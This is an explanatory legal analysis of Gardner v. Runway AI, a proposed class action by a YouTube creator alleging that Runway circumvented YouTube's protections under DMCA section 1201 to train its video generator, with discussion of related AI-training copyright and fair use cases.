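# Gardner v. Runway AI: the YouTube creators' lawsuit over videos used to train a video generator

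## The lawsuit and the law it relies on

*Gardner v. Runway AI, Inc.* is a lawsuit over the alleged use of YouTube videos to train an AI video generator. David Vance Gardner, a YouTube creator, filed it on 23 February 2026 in the federal district court in Los Angeles. He alleges that Runway AI, a New York company, got past YouTube's technical protections, downloaded creators' videos with automated tools and trained its software on them without permission. He is suing for himself and asks to represent all creators in the United States whose videos Runway took in this way.

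In *David Vance Gardner v. Runway AI, Inc*, Gardner's lawyers, Wolfson and Greenbaum (2026), base the main claim on section 1201 of the US copyright statute. That section, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), bans getting around digital locks on copyrighted works, among other things. The complaint also includes claims for unfair competition under California law and for unjust enrichment, meaning profit made unfairly at someone else's expense. It does not claim copyright infringement.

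Runway's spokespeople did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment the next day, according to *YouTuber sues Runway AI in latest copyright class action over AI training* (Brittain, 2026). No court has yet found that Runway did what Gardner describes. The suit is one of dozens that authors, artists and other creators have brought against technology companies over AI training. Other YouTubers were already suing companies including OpenAI, Nvidia, Snap, Meta and ByteDance, Brittain reported. Runway was already a defendant in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which visual artists brought over image generators, according to *Gardner, YouTube creator, sues Runway AI. Copyright cases hit 84*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases.

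### The parties

Gardner lives in Los Angeles County and runs one or more YouTube channels with original videos. The complaint gives little else about him.

Runway is a Delaware corporation with its main office in New York. Three alumni of New York University's Tisch School of the Arts, Cristóbal Valenzuela, Anastasis Germanidis and Alejandro Matamala-Ortiz, founded it in 2018, according to *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元*, an article on the Chinese business-news site TMTPost. Gardner's lawyers name only one Runway model, Gen-3, which the company released in 2024. Gen-3 generated short video clips from users' written descriptions of scenes, known as prompts.

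Runway (2025) introduced a later model, Gen-4.5, on 1 December 2025 and reported that it came first in a text-to-video ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Runway's home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, still presents Gen-4.5 as the company's leading video model. Its newest releases are mostly "world models". An ordinary video generator produces a finished clip, whereas a world model produces video continuously and changes it in response to the user's actions, much like a video game. The latest is GWM Worlds 2, which Runway's *Research Papers* dates to 3 September 2026.

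Runway's main products are now a suite of tools for making and editing video, images and audio, a platform for software developers, and a simulation toolkit for robotics. The company says more than 60 million people use the suite. Germanidis, now co-chief executive, told the French business site Journal du Net that storytelling is still the core of the business, in the interview *Anastasis Germanidis (Runway) : "Les modèles de Runway seront extrêmement utiles en robotique"* (2026). Runway also resells access to other companies' models. Its *Product Updates & Changelog* for November 2026 includes a new version of Seedance, a video generator from ByteDance, which is a defendant in a similar suit by YouTubers.

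Runway raised $315 million from investors less than two weeks before Gardner sued, as Valenzuela (2026) announced in *New Funding to Scale World Simulation*. Bloomberg's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026) attributed that valuation to a person familiar with the deal. TMTPost gave the same valuation in September 2026, when Runway disclosed that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions and contracts, had passed $200 million. Runway did not break that figure down by product, so outsiders cannot tell how much comes from video generation.

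Gardner is suing over technical barriers that he did not build and does not operate. Google, which owns YouTube, operates them but is not a party to the case. Clark, Victor and colleagues reported in *Google Invests in AI Startup Runway to Wrest Cloud Business From AWS* that Google was investing in Runway, the defendant, at a valuation of around $1.5 billion.

### Why a video generator needs so many videos

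Engineers train a video generator by showing it a very large number of existing clips, usually with text describing them, and adjusting its internal settings until its output resembles real footage. The model learns how things look and move from these clips rather than from rules written by engineers. A clip of water filling a bucket shows only one bucket, from one angle, in one light. To depict water convincingly in any scene a customer might ask for, the model needs examples of pouring, splashing and dripping under many conditions, and the same is true of faces, animals, traffic and cloth. It also has to keep an object's appearance consistent from one frame to the next while the camera moves. Runway advertised these qualities on its launch page for Gen-4.5, describing objects with realistic weight and momentum, liquids that flow properly, and strands of hair that stay coherent over time.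 YouTube is an obvious source of training clips because it has so much video on almost every subject.

Footage can affect products beyond the first one it helps train. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes the company's first family of world models as built on top of Gen-4.5. Germanidis told Journal du Net that his team had started from Gen-4.5 and altered it to generate one image after another, under the user's control. What a video model has learned can therefore carry over into tools for robots and games. The complaint does not address whether anything from Gen-3's training data carried over to Gen-4.5.

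### What section 1201 forbids

Ordinary copyright law covers what people do with a work, such as copying or selling it, while Section 1201 covers the technological measures that protect it. The section's central term is circumvention, which means avoiding, bypassing, removing or disabling such a measure without the copyright owner's authority. Descrambling or decrypting a file without that authority is circumvention.

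Section 1201 distinguishes between two kinds of lock. Access controls determine whether someone can reach a work, and section 1201(a) bans bypassing them. Copy controls restrict copying or other uses of a work that someone can already reach. Section 1201(b) bans dealing in tools that bypass copy controls, but not the act of bypassing them.

A paid film site can have both an access control, such as a password that keeps non-subscribers out, and a copy control, such as software that lets subscribers watch a film but stops them saving it. Someone who breaks in without a password violates section 1201(a). If a subscriber defeats the block on saving, that act does not itself violate section 1201, although the resulting copy may infringe copyright. A business that sells a program for defeating the block may well violate section 1201(b).

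YouTube's barrier is harder to classify as an access control or a copy control. Anyone can watch most of its videos for free, which suggests that nothing controls access. But YouTube streams the videos without giving ordinary viewers the underlying files, and Wolfson and Greenbaum argue that a company that downloads those files has accessed something viewers never get. If the barrier controls only copying, section 1201(a) does not cover the act Gardner complains of, and his main claim fails.

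Defendants in similar cases have contested this point. Apple told a California federal court that the YouTubers suing it had chosen the wrong part of the law, the legal news service Law360 reported in *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. Udio, which makes an AI music generator and was sued by Sony Music, made a related argument in New York about YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that scrambles the address of a video file. Udio called the cipher a copy control, but Sony said it was also an access control. Judge Hellerstein let Sony's claim go ahead, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio's motion to dismiss DMCA anti-circumvention claim* (2026).

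A court has held that systems can count as access controls even if they block only automated programs, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Reddit, the discussion site, sued the AI search company Perplexity and SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool (software that collects web content in bulk). They had allegedly bypassed systems that stop programs from collecting Reddit posts from Google's search results. These systems included CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. People could still read the posts freely. The court's reasoning helps Gardner, though the ruling came early in the Reddit case and did not concern YouTube's system.

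Gardner's lawyers also count YouTube's terms of service, which forbid automated collection, among the site's protective measures. The terms are a contract that sets rules for users but does not physically stop anyone from breaking them, and whether they can count as a technological measure is in dispute.

### How a proposed class action moves through court

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same grievance. This suits cases in which many people each have a claim too small to justify a separate lawsuit. Gardner's suit is so far only a proposed class action, because a judge has to approve the group before Gardner can represent it. Without that approval, a judgment would bind only Gardner and Runway. Wolfson and Greenbaum estimate that the group has more than a million members.

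The case begins with the complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out his version of the facts, the laws he thinks the defendant broke and what he wants from the court. Law360's docket page, *David Vance Gardner v. Runway AI, Inc* (2026), lists Dolly M. Gee as the judge and 2:26-cv-01941 as the case number.

A defendant will often respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early because the complaint states no valid claim even if every fact in it is true. The judge weighs no evidence at this stage, and the plaintiff only has to describe a plausible violation. For instance, a California judge refused to dismiss the YouTubers' suit against ByteDance because the creators had plausibly alleged harm and the circumvention of at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. ByteDance could still dispute those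 allegations later in the case.

If the case survives, it moves to discovery, the stage in which each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Discovery is very important in suits over AI training because the defendant usually holds the records of what it downloaded and how. Gardner's complaint relies on press reports for much of its account of Runway's methods. One key allegation is that automated scrapers let Runway avoid YouTube's detection systems. Gardner makes it "on information and belief", the standard phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet show from his own knowledge.

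The judge usually decides whether to certify a class after the parties have gathered at least some of this evidence. The judge considers whether the group is too large for its members to sue one by one, whether the named plaintiff's claim is typical of theirs, and whether he and his lawyers would represent them properly. For a class seeking money, the judge must also find that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ from person to person. This decision often determines how much a case is worth, because a company facing claims from a million creators has a much stronger reason to negotiate than a company facing only one.

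The case can then go to trial, and Gardner has asked for a jury. If the important facts are not in dispute, the judge can decide the case without a trial. The parties can also settle at any stage, but the judge must approve a settlement that binds a certified class.

When several people sue the same company over the same events, a judge may consolidate their suits, so they proceed as one, and appoint interim lead lawyers for all the plaintiffs. Judge Kaplan did both with two other YouTubers' suits against Runway in New York, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Ace Cam, Businessing suits v. Runway AI now consolidated* (2026). The blog expected Gardner's case to join them.

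### Timeline

Where only the date of a news report is known, the entry gives that date.

- 25 July 2024: Samantha Cole of the news site 404 Media reports, from a leaked Runway spreadsheet, that the company collected YouTube videos for AI training.
- 20 September 2025: Alex Reisner reports in *The Atlantic* on collections of YouTube videos for AI training.
- 23 February 2026: Gardner sues Runway in Los Angeles.
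- 3 March 2026: Weld (2026), in *Another YouTuber Sues Runway AI Over Alleged Scraping*, reports a further suit against the company.
- 15 April 2026: Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that Sony Music's claim over the rolling cipher can go ahead against Udio.
- 28 May 2026: Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports the consolidation of the two New York suits against Runway.
- 24 August 2026: Snap must face YouTubers' claims, MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports.
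- Early October 2026: A California judge refuses to dismiss the YouTubers' suit against ByteDance.
- 12 October 2026: Apple must face a similar claim, MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reports.
- By early November 2026: A New York federal judge refuses to dismiss a proposed class action against Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

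## What Gardner's complaint says and asks for

Gardner's complaint is 14 pages long, and only about four of them deal with the facts. In those pages, Wolfson and Greenbaum distinguish watching a video from obtaining its file. The main claim depends on this distinction.

### The argument, step by step

Gardner first argues that creators keep the copyright in the videos they upload and give YouTube and its users a limited licence to use them through the site. Viewers get temporary access through a stream, usually with advertising, whereas a download is a lasting copy that someone can use or pass on without YouTube. According to Wolfson and Greenbaum, YouTube's technical measures stop ordinary viewers from downloading videos directly. Its terms of service also forbid automated access.

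Two further allegations seem aimed at replies Runway might make. Runway could point out that YouTube itself offers downloads to subscribers of Premium, its paid service, but the lawyers say that these stay inside YouTube's app and play offline for at most 29 days. Runway could also suggest that creators had agreed to AI training, but the YouTube setting that allows outside companies to train on a creator's videos is off unless the creator turns it on.

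Finally, the lawyers allege that Runway took the files anyway, using automated scraping tools along with downloading software that helped it avoid detection, and built Gen-3 with the videos. They also allege that Runway neither asked creators for permission nor paid them. They base the claim about the tools on what a former Runway employee told a journalist.

### YouTube's terms of service

The terms that Gardner's lawyers cite, YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), took effect on 15 December 2023 and are still in force. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, detected a new version of the page in April 2026, but the effective date had not changed. 404 Media reported that Runway released Gen-3 in June 2024, so the terms already applied by then. Gardner does not say when Runway downloaded the videos, and an earlier version of the terms may have covered some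 of the downloading.

YouTube's terms allow people to watch videos for personal, non-commercial use. The complaint quotes a rule against downloading or reproducing content unless the service allows it, or YouTube and any relevant rights holders have agreed in writing. It also paraphrases the rule against automated access, but leaves out two exceptions. Public search engines may access the site automatically if they follow its robots.txt file, which lists what automated programs may collect, and anyone else may do so with YouTube's prior written permission.

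Gardner alleges that Runway had no consent from creators, but he never says directly that it had none from YouTube. This leaves a small gap, given the exception for written permission. Google's investment in Runway raises the question of whether YouTube gave permission, though an investment is not a licence to download videos. The Section 1201 claim also depends on whether the copyright owner gave authority, and according to Gardner, the creators are the copyright owners.

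YouTube also forbids users to circumvent or disable any part of the service, including security features and features that restrict copying or limit use. The complaint does not quote this rule, though it is the one closest to its main claim. The rule would help Gardner show that YouTube objects to people bypassing its technical barriers. However, Runway could argue that the rule's mention of copying suggests the barriers are copy controls, which section 1201(a) does not cover.

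The licence terms mostly support Gardner's account. Creators keep ownership. Other users may use a video only as YouTube's features allow, such as by playing it or embedding it in another site, and get no right to use it independently of YouTube. YouTube's own licence is much broader: it covers the business of YouTube and its affiliates, and YouTube can sublicense or transfer it to others. The complaint mentions YouTube's right to make money from videos and says that no other entity receives this right, but it does not discuss sublicensing. The scope of YouTube's licence would matter if Runway claimed to have Google's permission.

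Two other clauses in YouTube's terms could cause trouble for a plaintiff who relies heavily on those terms. Runway probably could not use either one, because the agreement is between YouTube and each user, and Gardner is not suing for breach of contract. One clause sends all claims relating to the terms or the service to courts in Santa Clara County, California, whereas Gardner sued in Los Angeles. The other requires claims related to the service to be brought within a year, and Gardner sued 19 months after 404 Media published its report.

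### Premium downloads

The 29-day limit on Premium downloads is less final than the complaint suggests. According to YouTube's help page for Premium subscribers, a device has to reconnect to the internet after 29 days so that the app can check whether the video is still available. If it isn't, the app removes the download. The limit therefore applies to how long someone can stay offline, and in some countries it is 48 hours. Subscribers can also download videos on a computer through several ordinary web browsers if they are signed in to their account.

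The complaint's statement that YouTube gives ordinary users no way to download videos is also too broad outside the United States. In some countries, people without a Premium subscription can save certain videos in the mobile app, according to YouTube's *Watch videos offline on mobile in select countries & regions*. They usually have to reconnect to the internet every 48 hours.

Neither correction weakens Gardner's argument much. YouTube controls these downloads and can withdraw them, which is quite different from letting someone keep a video file. Runway could still use the downloads to argue that YouTube does not block viewers' access to the videos and only restricts what they can do with a copy.

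### The setting for training by outside companies

YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* confirms what the complaint says about the setting, which is off by default. A creator who turns it on can choose companies from a list or allow all outside companies, including unlisted ones. YouTube may then share the creator's eligible videos with those companies if every other rights holder has also agreed. YouTube does not arrange any payment.

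Runway was on the list when YouTube introduced the setting, according to The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train*. Some creators may therefore have given Runway permission, and the class definition does not exclude them. This permission is easy to check because Google offers software developers a public interface that shows, without a login, whether outside companies may train on a given video.

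The timing is a bigger problem for Gardner. Tubefilter's *YouTube will let creators consent to AI training* (2024) reported the new setting in December 2024, six months after Runway released Gen-3. Gardner cannot use the setting to show that Runway ignored a creator's choice when it collected the training videos, because the setting did not exist yet. The setting is more relevant to any videos Runway collected later, but Gen-3 is the only model the complaint names.

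The setting also does not appear to block downloads. YouTube presents it as a way for creators to give permission, and refers to its terms of service for the ban on scraping. The setting therefore helps show that creators did not consent, but it is weak evidence of a technological measure.

Wolfson and Greenbaum go too far when they say that YouTube "guaranteed" creators that it required their consent before anyone used their works to train generative AI. Google trains its own models on YouTube videos, and creators cannot opt out, as TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* reported. One of those models is Veo 3, a video generator like Runway's. Any promise YouTube made covered only outside companies. Runway is an outside company, so this does not excuse it, but it weakens the suggestion that creators uploaded their videos believing nobody would train AI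 on them.

### The three claims

The first claim is for circumvention under section 1201(a). Wolfson and Greenbaum argue that YouTube's terms and "other protections" are technological measures under the law, and that Runway violated the law by extracting videos. They call every violation wilful and count each "extraction or use" of a video separately.

Counting each use of a file as a separate violation is hard to justify. Downloading a protected file might involve circumvention, but training a model on a file already on Runway's computers does not, unless the file has another technical protection. This affects how much money is at stake, since Gardner wants damages for every violation.

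The second claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Gardner alleges all three. He says Runway's conduct was unlawful because it violated section 1201(a), so this part of the claim would probably fail if the first claim did. He says it was unfair because the harm to creators outweighed any benefit. His fraud argument is weaker, because a fraudulent practice under this law is one likely to deceive the public, and Gardner says he relied on YouTube's statements, not on anything Runway told him. Taking videos without consent and ignoring YouTube's terms don't obviously deceive creators.

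In the third claim, for unjust enrichment, Gardner asks that Runway hand over its profits from the creators' work. The complaint does not specify which state's law governs this claim, although the class is nationwide.

The wording of this claim could leave it open to preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect the same rights. Wolfson and Greenbaum write that Runway "violated rights conferred by copyright law" and the creators' rights to control, license and use their works. That description makes it easier for Runway to argue that the claim belongs under federal law. More careful wording might help, but only if Gardner can identify a wrong that is really different from copying his videos.

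Gardner does not sue for breach of contract, although Brittain reported that he accused Runway of violating YouTube's terms. He uses the terms to support his other claims, mainly to show what YouTube and its creators had not allowed.

### The proposed class and the relief sought

The proposed class consists of creators and rights holders in the United States whose YouTube videos Runway accessed "at the file level" by circumventing YouTube's protections. The definition includes companies as well as people, sets no dates, and does not require a copyright registration. Gardner's lawyers reserve the right to change it after seeing evidence from Runway.

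The class definition is partly circular. A creator belongs to the class only if Runway circumvented YouTube's protections, which is what the lawsuit is supposed to decide. If Runway won on that point, the class could have no members and the judgment could bind only Gardner. Gardner's lawyers could avoid this by defining the class as the creators whose videos Runway downloaded, whether or not the downloading was illegal.

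Gardner's lawyers, Wolfson and Greenbaum, assert without explaining their estimate that the class has more than a million members. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the complaint, which cites reporting that Runway scraped thousands of YouTube channels and videos. The complaint also cites a figure of 15 million videos, but that covers several companies. Even a few thousand members would be too many to sue one by one, so the estimate matters more for the amount of money at stake.

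Gardner asks the judge to certify the class, declare that the circumvention was wilful, and award statutory damages up to the legal maximum for each violation. He also seeks other damages, including punitive damages, along with restitution, Runway's profits, interest and lawyers' fees. The complaint gives no total but says more than $5 million is in dispute, the threshold for bringing many large class actions in federal court. Some of these requests cannot apply to every claim. For instance, the Unfair Competition Law allows private plaintiffs to seek restitution and court orders, but not damages.

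He also wants an injunction, a court order requiring Runway to do or stop doing something. As drafted, it would forbid Runway from infringing creators' "exclusive rights under federal law". That is the language of a copyright infringement suit, which Gardner has not brought. An order against circumventing YouTube's protections would fit the case better. Gardner does not specifically ask in the complaint for an order that Runway delete Gen-3 or retrain it without the videos.

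### Gaps that could matter

The most serious gap in the complaint is that Wolfson and Greenbaum do not name any of Gardner's channels or videos. They allege that Runway used his works but do not explain how they know. Even in a class action, a plaintiff must have been harmed himself, and evidence that Runway took thousands of other people's videos does not show that it took Gardner's. Runway could reasonably ask the judge to dismiss the case on this ground.

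Ali Spagnola's suit against Runway, filed four days later, is more specific. She identified her channel, which has over 2.59 million subscribers, and alleged that Runway scraped more than 1,200 of her videos, according to AI Law Wiki's *Ali Spagnola v Runway AI YouTube Scraping 2026* (2026). Gardner could add similar details if he has them. He would also need to say when he uploaded his videos, since Runway cannot have trained Gen-3 on videos uploaded after training ended.

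The complaint does not mention a copyright registration either, but this matters less because registration is mainly required for infringement suits. Section 1201(a) protects works under copyright, so Gardner will at least have to show that his videos are under copyright and that he owns them.

The complaint also says little about YouTube's technical barriers. It mentions streaming-only access, controls against direct downloads, and unspecified "detection mechanisms", but does not explain how any of them work or how Runway got past them. It never mentions the rolling cipher, which other YouTubers named as one of YouTube's access controls in a brief opposing OpenAI's motion to dismiss (Ted Entertainment, 2026). A federal magistrate judge in California had already accepted that the cipher could count as an access control, in a dispute between two YouTubers. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping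 YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* (2026) reported that ruling 18 days before Gardner sued.

The Reddit case shows the kind of detail that can get a plaintiff past a motion to dismiss. Reddit alleged that SerpApi's tool misidentified the software making its requests and used proxies, which are intermediary computers that hide where a request comes from. The court found this description of circumvention plausible, according to Loeb & Loeb. Gardner's nearest equivalent is the former employee's account of software that avoided detection. That may be enough for a lenient judge, but the claim would be much safer if Gardner named the barrier and the method used to bypass it. He can take a description of the cipher from the other suits, but he still needs a factual basis for saying that Runway bypassed it.

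The complaint also mistakes what the law covers when it treats the terms of service as "effective technological measures." Under the statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, a measure controls access if someone ordinarily has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A written rule doesn't require any such step. The complaint is also inconsistent, since it earlier describes the terms as contractual restrictions that work alongside technical measures. If a judge rejects the terms as a measure, the claim can continue on the technical barriers alone, so the complaint's vague description of those barriers matters a great deal.

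One sentence about streaming could also hurt Gardner. Wolfson and Greenbaum write that YouTube users have a right "of access, not possession", meaning that they may watch videos but not keep them. Runway could quote the sentence as an admission that viewers already have access, so the lawyers would do better to drop it.

### Errors that an amendment would fix

The complaint's references to section 1201(b) look like a drafting error. The introduction and the heading of the first claim cite only section 1201(a), and Chat GPT Is Eating the World described the suit as a 1201(a) case. One of the questions listed as common to the class is whether Runway trafficked in circumvention technology under section 1201(b), but the wording quoted there, about tools that defeat access controls, comes from section 1201(a)(2). The next question is whether Runway violated section 1201(b) by circumventing YouTube's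 measures, but that provision does not ban the act of circumvention.

Gardner could easily correct the citations, but it would be harder to turn them into a real claim. The court in the Reddit case distinguished between companies that make circumvention tools and companies that use them, and Gardner describes Runway as a user. He does not allege that it sold or gave scraping software to anyone. The ban also covers manufacturing such tools, so evidence that Runway built its own might support an additional claim. Gardner does not say in the complaint who made the software.

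Other errors are harmless. Gardner asks the judge to declare that "Defendant YouTube" circumvented copyright protections, although YouTube is not a defendant and the rest of the complaint clearly accuses Runway. The paragraph numbers jump from 39 to 49 and later start again at 49, so a citation to paragraph 55 could refer to either of two passages. The lawyers cite an irrelevant provision of the federal racketeering law to show that Los Angeles is a proper place to sue, but they also cite the ordinary rule. The complaint also says that Runway has information about the people who accessed "their content", when it should refer to the creators whose content Runway allegedly accessed.

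Federal rules let a plaintiff amend a complaint once without permission, up to 21 days after the defendant answers it or moves to dismiss. Judges often allow changes after that. Gardner's lawyers could easily correct the citations, the numbering and the name of the defendant, but they may not be able to identify a video of his that Runway took.

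## Why the suit claims circumvention and not copyright infringement

Gardner accuses Runway of copying creators' videos without permission, but his suit claims circumvention under section 1201(a), not copyright infringement. His lawyers do not explain the choice in the complaint, though registration and fair use are probably the reasons. A creator has to register a work before suing for infringement, and an AI company can answer an infringement claim by arguing fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. A circumvention claim does not require registration, and fair use may be no defence to it.

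The table compares the main claims open to a YouTube creator. Gardner makes all of them except infringement.

| Claim | Registration needed? | Is fair use a defence? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Yes, for US works | Yes | Few creators register their videos |
| Circumvention under section 1201(a) | No | Unsettled | Showing that YouTube's barrier is an access control |
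| Unfair competition (California) | No | Not directly | Preemption |
| Unjust enrichment | No | Not directly | Preemption |

### Registration

A creator owns the copyright in a video as soon as they record it, but section 411(a) of the copyright statute requires the owner of a US work to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the owner cannot sue until the Office has acted on the application.

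Book publishers and record companies routinely register their works with the Copyright Office. Most YouTube creators don't, because each application takes time and money, and a typical video earns too little to justify it. An infringement suit, which generally requires registration, would therefore exclude most of them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors brought over books used for AI training, the class covered only books registered within certain time limits. A similar rule would exclude most of the million or more creators Gardner hopes to represent.

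Gardner could register his videos now and then sue for infringement, but the claim would be worth much less. Under section 412, an owner who registers after the infringement began usually cannot recover statutory damages (fixed sums that need no proof of loss) or lawyers' fees. Each creator would instead have to prove what they had lost, or how much of Runway's profit came from their videos. That would be extremely difficult, because a model is trained on a vast number of clips. Copyright claims also have a three-year time limit. If it started when 404 Media reported on Runway's spreadsheet in July 2024, it will expire in July 2027.

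The registration requirement in section 411(a) applies only to infringement suits. Section 1203, which lets people sue over circumvention, is open to "any person injured" and does not mention registration. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge in Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity read those words broadly and rejected SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners can sue. Gardner says he owns the copyright in his videos, so he should have less trouble on this point than Reddit, which mostly hosts other people's posts.

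### Fair use and AI training at the end of 2026

Judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose and character, the nature of the original work, how much of that work the user took, and the effect on the original's market. Under the first factor, a use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. None of the leading rulings on AI training concerns a video generator.

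Two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025. In one of the cases, *Bartz*, Judge Alsup held that training AI models on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The ruling could help Runway because Alsup approved of training, or hurt it because he judged how Anthropic obtained its books separately from how it used them. Creators post their own videos on YouTube for anyone to watch, so the site is not a pirate library, but a judge might still see little difference between downloading a pirated book and getting past a barrier to download a video.

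Two days later, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors. He found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). But Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. He was especially interested in "market dilution", the theory that a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing works even if it never copies a particular book.

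That theory might suit YouTube creators better than novelists. Creators depend on advertising and viewers' attention, and people can post AI-generated videos on the same site. But Gen-3 produced only short clips, and creators would need evidence that such clips had reduced their views or income.

Neither ruling settles whether other companies' training is fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stressed that each judge ruled on the evidence before him. It also noted that the Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not.

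The most important ruling against an AI company came on 29 September 2026 from the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. To help train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos containing legal questions and passages from judges' opinions. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair.

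The Third Circuit upheld a February 2025 decision by Judge Bibas, the first US ruling on fair use in AI training, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*. Bibas had found that purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters, while the other two fair use factors favoured Ross. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported that the Third Circuit called the use "minimally transformative at best". The court saw training as only an intermediate step towards a competing product.

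Runway has good arguments that its case differs from Ross's. Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched, whereas few people would cancel a YouTube subscription because they had bought a video generator. Ross's system also returned only passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing new. The judges pointed out that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers still expected both sides in pending suits to test the reasoning, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Creators could argue that Runway's training was likewise just a step towards selling video. A Los Angeles judge can consider the ruling but does not have to follow it.

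The next major ruling will probably come from New York. In September 2026, the parties to the combined copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Stein to decide fair use without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*) and had not ruled by mid-November. The US government is among those arguing for fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

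Runway and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, publicly backed OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). Runway would probably use the same defence if creators sued it for infringement.

Some of the briefs address whether it matters how a company obtained its training material, a question close to Gardner's case. Sag (2026), a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that training is highly transformative and that judges should weigh unsavoury sources only as part of market harm. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that knowingly using pirated material should count heavily against fair use. If Stein adopts the Alliance's view, YouTube creators who have registered their videos will have more reason to sue for infringement.

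The market dilution theory is also in dispute. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, explains that the Authors Alliance, a writers' group, opposes it as contrary to copyright precedent and fears it would spread beyond AI.

Judges in other cases are still considering whether AI training is fair use. At a hearing on 21 October, a California judge seemed open to the argument that Anthropic's training on song lyrics was fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that nine days later she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of AI output at issue.

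Runway would therefore have a serious fair use defence to an infringement claim, though it could not count on winning. Judges seldom decide fair use before both sides have gathered evidence about the training, the product and the market, so the creators could spend years on an expensive case and still lose, as the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did.

### Circumvention depends on how Runway got the files

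Section 1201(a) prohibits bypassing an access control, which would have happened before any training. If YouTube's barrier is an access control and Runway bypassed it without the copyright owner's authority, the violation was complete at that point, whatever Runway later did with the videos. In 1998, a House committee compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book.

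The most important evidence for Gardner therefore concerns Runway's downloading. He does not have to prove that Gen-3 can reproduce his videos or that its output competes with them. But a circumvention claim does not cover everything an infringement claim would. If Runway got some videos from a collection that another company had already downloaded, it might have infringed copyright by copying them, but it would not have bypassed YouTube's barrier itself. Gardner also cannot use section 1201(a) to challenge a Gen-3 clip that closely resembles one of his videos.

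### The link to infringement

Courts disagree about whether circumvention is illegal when it is unconnected to copyright infringement. This disagreement affects how much a successful fair use argument would protect Runway.

Under section 1201(c)(1), nothing in section 1201 affects "defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use". Runway could cite this as evidence that Congress wanted to preserve fair use, but the text refers only to defences to infringement, and Gardner's main claim does not allege infringement. The appeals court for New York also read the provision narrowly in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for decrypting DVDs. It held that section 1201 targets the breaking of digital barriers and leaves later uses of the material to ordinary copyright law.

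The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mainly hears patent cases, took a different approach in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). Chamberlain made garage door openers whose remote controls sent a changing code. Skylink sold a universal remote that worked with the openers without using that code. Chamberlain argued that Skylink was selling a tool for getting around the protection on the openers' copyrighted software.

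The court ruled for Skylink. Homeowners were entitled to use the software in the openers they had bought, and opening a garage door did not infringe anyone's copyright. The judges held that section 1201 covers only access that is reasonably related to the rights copyright law protects. They reasoned that otherwise a manufacturer could put one copyrighted sentence in a product, add trivial encryption and stop customers from using competitors' accessories.

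In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement. MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically and evaded the software Blizzard used to detect such bots. The court held that players who used the program broke Blizzard's rules but did not infringe its copyright. It still held MDY liable under section 1201(a).

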